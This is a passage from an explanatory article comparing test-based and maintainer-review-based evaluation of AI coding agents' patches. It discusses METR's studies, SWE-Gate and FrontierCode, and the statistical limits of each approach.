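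It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. Scores based on tests rose 9.6 points a year faster than those based on maintainers' decisions, but the standard error was 5.5 points, and the difference shrank when METR included only models that had led the field at release. The LessWrong post *Are LLMs not getting better* reanalysed the maintainers' acceptance rates by predicting each model's rate from those of the others. A flat line predicted the rates better than a rising one, and the post concluded that models had not improved at programming for over a year, but five models are too few to support that conclusion. METR's study also includes no model from the generation of Claude Opus 5, which by September 2026 scored 97% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Vals AI.

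### Broken code and poor style

METR sorted the reasons for rejection into faults in core functionality, damage to other code, poor code quality, and undocumented reasons. It plots the split for each model but gives no overall percentage. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections to basic functional errors. A Java specialist points out in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) that damage to other code was rarely the reason.

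Other studies allow a rough estimate of how many rejections were due to functional faults. The extra tests in SWE-ABS rejected 15% to 20% of the accepted patches from a different set of agents. If a similar share of METR's patches were broken, functional faults would explain a quarter to a third of the rejections, since the maintainers turned down about 60% of the patches.

The mix of reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more functional faults among its passing patches. Many attempts that would have failed the tests with earlier models passed with Claude 4 Opus and had only quality problems. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved mainly in quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

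### What the gold patches show about reviewers

If every gold patch deserved its original merge, the maintainers wrongly rejected 15 of 47 good patches (32%). Some of those rejections were probably not mistakes, because a project's standards can rise over the years and the first reviewer may have been lenient. The requested changes can also be minor. On average, the maintainers rated the gold patches as 90% of the way to a mergeable state, so METR thinks much of the disagreement was over final details. In an older study by Le, Bao and colleagues, all five developers gave the same verdict on only 62% of patches.

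The control group has only 47 patches, so the 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from about 54% to 80%. That range would put the adjusted gap anywhere from 16 to 29 points. METR's error bars leave out this uncertainty.

Dividing by the gold patches' acceptance rate also assumes that reviewers never accept a bad patch. The earlier formula, *q* = (*P* − *B*) ÷ (*A* − *B*), shows how much this assumption affects the estimate of an agent's true success rate *q*, the share of its patches that deserve merging. *P* is the share that maintainers accept, *A* is the chance that a maintainer accepts a deserving patch, and *B* is the chance that a maintainer accepts an undeserving one.

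With *A* = 0.68, *B* = 0 and 40% accepted, *q* is 0.40 ÷ 0.68, or 59%. If *B* were 0.10, *q* would be (0.40 − 0.10) ÷ (0.68 − 0.10), or 52%. METR couldn't estimate *B* from gold patches, because they are all supposed to be good. It would have needed a second control group of patches with known faults.

Maintainers sometimes merge code that doesn't work as described, so a merge doesn't show that a change works. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined coding agents' changes that were meant to speed up programs. Of 30 merged changes, nine gave no significant speedup on the main workload or slowed it down. Nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs that their tests didn't cover. For most of the 30, the accompanying tests also passed on the old, slow code.

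### An earlier comparison on 18 tasks

METR's *Research update towards reconciling slowdown with time horizons* (2025) reported a smaller comparison about seven months earlier. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two projects with high standards, the JavaScript library stdlib-js and the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The agent passed the developers' tests in 38% of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 points.

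METR's staff then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks, checking for five kinds of fault. None of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood. These counts follow from METR's percentages:

| Fault | Patches that failed the tests (11) | Patches that passed (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests for the new code | 10 | 4 |
| Missing or incorrect documentation | 8 of 9 | 3 |
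| Formatting or typing errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 7 | 2 |

In this small sample, the tests separated working code from broken code fairly well, but they were little help in finding the other faults, which were common in both groups. One patch that passed added a function for splitting text without breaking up an emoji. METR judged that it worked just like the human version, but the agent had ignored an existing helper function, added needless input checks, and left out tests and documentation. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to fix this patch, and an average of 26 minutes across the four passing patches.

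This result is harsher than the 2026 one partly because the reviewers counted missing tests as a fault. They would have rejected every patch even without that requirement, since each had at least three of the five faults. The sample is also very small, with only four passing patches. If reviewers accepted 40% of such patches, they would reject all four about 13% of the time.

### Turning review comments into tests

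Some reviewer requests are concrete enough to test. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from such requests in *SWE-Gate*. They collected review comments from merged pull requests in established Python projects and had a language model extract each explicit request. They then discarded requests about formatting, naming or documentation, and any others that a test could not check.

An agent transferred each remaining requirement, called a "constraint" in the paper, to a suitable place in another project. It planted a bug there, wrote an issue describing the symptoms, and wrote separate tests for the bug fix and the constraint. In one task, based on the data library pandas, the issue describes an error that should be raised when a user saves an unsupported data type, and the constraint is that the error message must name the type. A functional test checks for the error, and a constraint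 test checks the message for the name `complex128`.

The agent also wrote two repairs for each task, so that the researchers could confirm that the two sets of tests measure different things:

| Version of the project | Functional tests | Constraint tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before the planted bug | Pass | Not required |
| With the planted bug | Fail | Not required |
| Non-compliant repair | Pass | Fail |
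| Gold patch | Pass | Pass |

Every constraint test thus differentiates the gold patch from a repair that fixes the bug but ignores the reviewer's requirement. After review by a language model and then by people, 303 tasks from 75 projects remained.

Four models attempted each task once, with the constraint stated in the instructions. The researchers repeated the experiment without stating it.

| Model | Passed functional tests | Share of those that also passed constraint tests | Passed both | Passed both, constraint not stated |
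|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.9% | 70.5% | 52.8% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 66.7% | 64.4% | 42.9% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.7% | 64.2% | 39.6% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.2% | 46.4% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

GPT-5.5 passed the functional tests on 227 of the 303 tasks. It passed both sets of tests on 160, which is 70.5% of those 227 and 52.8% of all 303. Across the four models, 221 of the 644 patches that fixed the bug (34.3%) broke a constraint that the agent had in writing. When the agent didn't have the constraint in writing, the share rose to about 49%.

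Every model fixed fewer bugs when the constraint was stated, with drops ranging from 0.7 points for GPT-5.5 to 9.9 for GPT-5.4-mini. He and colleagues suggest that the extra requirement makes the repair more complex, but each model had only one attempt per task, so some of the drop may be due to chance.

The three stronger models had particular trouble with constraints that required a fix to cover more than the reported case. Among GPT-5.5's working repairs, 63.0% met a constraint of this type, compared with 81.6% for constraints about distinguishing a missing value from an empty one.

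The 34.3% doesn't estimate how often agents' patches would break a reviewer's requirement in ordinary work. The researchers kept only tasks where a natural repair could fix the bug and still violate the constraint, and the constraints came from reviewers of other projects. Many of the constraints also concern behaviour, such as the content of an error message, rather than just style. When the instructions omit such a detail, the constraint test has the same weakness as an over-strict official test.

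### Graders that combine tests with reviewers' criteria

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, runs a benchmark that grades patches on whether a maintainer would merge them. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe six ways of checking a patch:

| What the grader checks | How |
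|---|---|
| Behaviour | Runs hidden tests |
| Behaviour, where valid solutions vary widely | Has a language model adapt names and similar details so that the hidden tests fit the agent's code |
| Regressions, build and formatting | Runs the project's own commands |
| The agent's tests | Runs them on the base version, where they must fail |
| Scope | Limits which files the patch may change and by how much |
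| Code quality | Has a language model compare the patch with written criteria |

The task's author marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. The author also tries to cheat the grader with a deliberately bad solution, and writes a valid alternative to check that it passes.

These criteria cover more than a patch's behaviour. In one task, a C++ project needed all its warnings to be printed through a function, `LOG_WARNING`. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The printed text was identical to the preferred solution's, so comparing outputs with the gold patch would have found no difference. The patch still failed a blocker, because a later change to where `LOG_WARNING` writes would affect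 only the first line of each message.

The current edition, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), appeared in October with 43% more blockers per task. It puts more weight on thoroughness, for example by requiring an agent that fixes a bug in one place to find the same bug in similar code nearby. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. The scores are weighted, so they are not the share of patches a maintainer would merge.

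In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged. Audits often found overlooked cases in the merged code, and one found a security flaw. This is another sign that a merged patch is not always a good standard, although Cognition doesn't say how many of the differences corrected faults.

Outsiders can do little to check the grading. Cognition said in June that it didn't plan to publish the tasks, to keep them out of training data, and Epoch AI takes the scores on its *FrontierCode 1.1* page from Cognition's leaderboard. Cognition also advertises 81% fewer errors than SWE-Bench Pro, but describes these errors as false positives in one place and as misclassifications of any kind in another.

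Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark with a similar aim, reports a "tasteful solve rate". Snorkel AI (2026) found that Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved 33 tasks, for a score of 34.7%. Only 13 of those tasks were common to all three models, so their abilities were quite different despite the equal scores.

### Costs and evidence

Tests are much easier to repeat than human review. An evaluator can run the same tests on every new model within hours, whereas METR would need to bring its maintainers back. A failed test also gives a specific input and result that anyone can reproduce and dispute, while a verdict of "hard to maintain" depends on who gives it. Tests are also better at detecting regressions, because a reviewer can't tell from reading a change how it affects thousands of existing cases.

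Reviewers can apply unwritten requirements, such as reusing an existing function or keeping a public interface stable. They can also accept a valid solution that an over-strict test rejects. Wang, Yang and colleagues say that people come to trust code by reading it, tracing what it does and asking questions. They also found that agents' patches for SWE-bench Verified are consistently longer than the gold patches, which makes each review slower.

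An evaluator can reduce maintainers' work by using tests to discard clear failures and having maintainers review a random sample of the rest. Adding gold patches and patches with known faults to the sample would show how often reviewers reject gold patches and accept faulty ones. The sample needs a fairly large number of these controls, because the margin of error on a 68% acceptance rate is about 13 percentage points with 47 gold patches and 6.5 with 200.
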